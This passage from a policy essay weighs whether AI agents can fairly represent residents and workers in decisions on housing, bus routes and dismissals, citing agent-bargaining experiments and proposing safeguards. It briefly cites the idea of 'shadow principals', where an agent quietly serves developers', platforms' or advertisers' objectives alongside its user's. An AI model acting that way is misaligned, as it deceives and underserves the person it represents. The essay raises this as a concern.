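Personal agents could represent people who are looking for a home now, even if those people never hear about a particular building, which would be a major improvement on a project hearing. But Krier's agents learn what their owners want from conversations and past choices, so they can't represent someone who will move to the city in ten years or a child who will one day need the bus. A city could appoint an agent for such people, but whoever wrote its instructions would decide which preferences to attribute to them.

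People with agents might not get equal representation either. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. For the same item, agents using the stronger of two models got an average of $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. The median price was $12. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, so a renter with a weak agent could get a worse deal from a developer without noticing.

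Agents can also differ in influence when they discuss policy. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran 5,947 discussions in which agents representing simulated people divided a budget among four priorities. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if that person had told their agent to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or used Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the four rival models. In Anthropic's market, by contrast, telling agents to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Both experiments suggest the choice of model matters, but it is less clear whether people gain by telling their agents to be difficult.

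Anthis and colleagues also tried the process with 746 human participants. Most preferred to speak for themselves, but they liked being represented by an agent more than giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. The participants had no job or bus stop at stake, and the others in their discussions were AI agents, so the experiment can't show how real opponents would behave.

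Krier suggests publicly funded agents or vouchers for people who can't afford their own. These would give everyone some representation, but a basic agent might still face a much better one. An agent may also serve interests its user doesn't know about. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) calls developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" when an agent reflects their objectives as well as its user's.

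Making bargaining easier also removes some useful information. A commenter on Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute noted that the effort people make can show what they really want. A person who gives up an evening for a hearing probably cares about the result, whereas an agent could object to a thousand projects with little effort. Payments could show how much people care instead, but they also reflect how much money people have. Krier accepts part of this criticism and proposes equal votes instead of payments for matters such as neighborhood character. He also warns that agents could enable "digital NIMBYism at unprecedented scale", a problem he thinks better rules could solve.

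### Safeguards for AI consultation

A city or company could use simpler safeguards without giving everyone a bargaining agent. Nobody seems to have tested them on AI agents' actions, so the case for them is also inferred from other kinds of consultation.

Consulting on standing rules is the only practical choice for the small purchases, and it would help with the buses too. Before the agent drew any routes, residents could discuss how far people should have to walk and which places need evening service. La Raja and Saldin (2026) argue in *When public participation strengthens—and weakens—democratic governance* that participation works best at this early stage and can become a veto later. Their main example is Cape Wind, an offshore wind farm that 69% of Massachusetts residents supported in a 2010 poll. Opponents used hearings, appeals and lawsuits to delay it until the developer gave up in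 2017.

La Raja and Saldin think a statewide discussion before anyone chose the site could have dealt with objections in time. It might have, but wealthy opponents could still have sued. Many people also ignore a general rule until it removes their own bus stop. The agency should therefore consult again if the agent's plan would seriously harm people in a way nobody had considered, much as Montana does for buildings.

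A panel of residents chosen at random could advise on both the rules and the routes. If the city paid members for their time, the panel would include more taxpayers and night-shift workers than an open consultation. It still couldn't include future residents, and the agency could influence the result by choosing what to ask. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that people need room to challenge decisions in addition to orderly deliberation, which is a good reason to keep a right to object alongside any panel.

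A random panel would be a poor choice for the dismissals, because the 40 workers would lose their influence among people with nothing at stake. They need a representative who can see the company's figures and question the manager.

The city could also limit objections to a list of specific harms, such as losing the only step-free route to a clinic or having a journey take 20 minutes longer. Staff could check such claims against the timetable and count 300 copies of the same letter as one objection. But whoever wrote the list would control which harms counted, and experts could most easily fit their arguments to it. A person should also read objections that don't fit the list, since one written in advance would probably not have included sinking houses.

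Compensation would give people less reason to fight a change that benefits the city overall. The bus agency could pay $300 a year to everyone who lost a nearby stop, using a published formula so nobody had to bargain. It should pay people whether or not they objected, because paying only objectors would encourage objections. Money would be a poor substitute for a patient's only way to reach dialysis, so the agency would have to provide another ride. Severance pay also shouldn't excuse a company from explaining why its agent chose these 40 workers.

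Finally, the rules need a default for when nobody decides, because delay works as a veto only when an action has to wait. The new bus routes could start as a trial after fourteen days and end after six months unless the council renewed them, so the agency couldn't keep them running by ignoring objections. Purchases within the standing rules could go ahead immediately.

The dismissals need the opposite default. The workers should keep their jobs until a named manager has read their responses and given reasons. The company would have to pay their wages in the meantime, which would give the manager a reason to answer promptly. The agent could hold back the dismissal letters until the manager had answered, but the company controls the agent's instructions, so the workers' representative would need access to the agent's records to check that it had waited.
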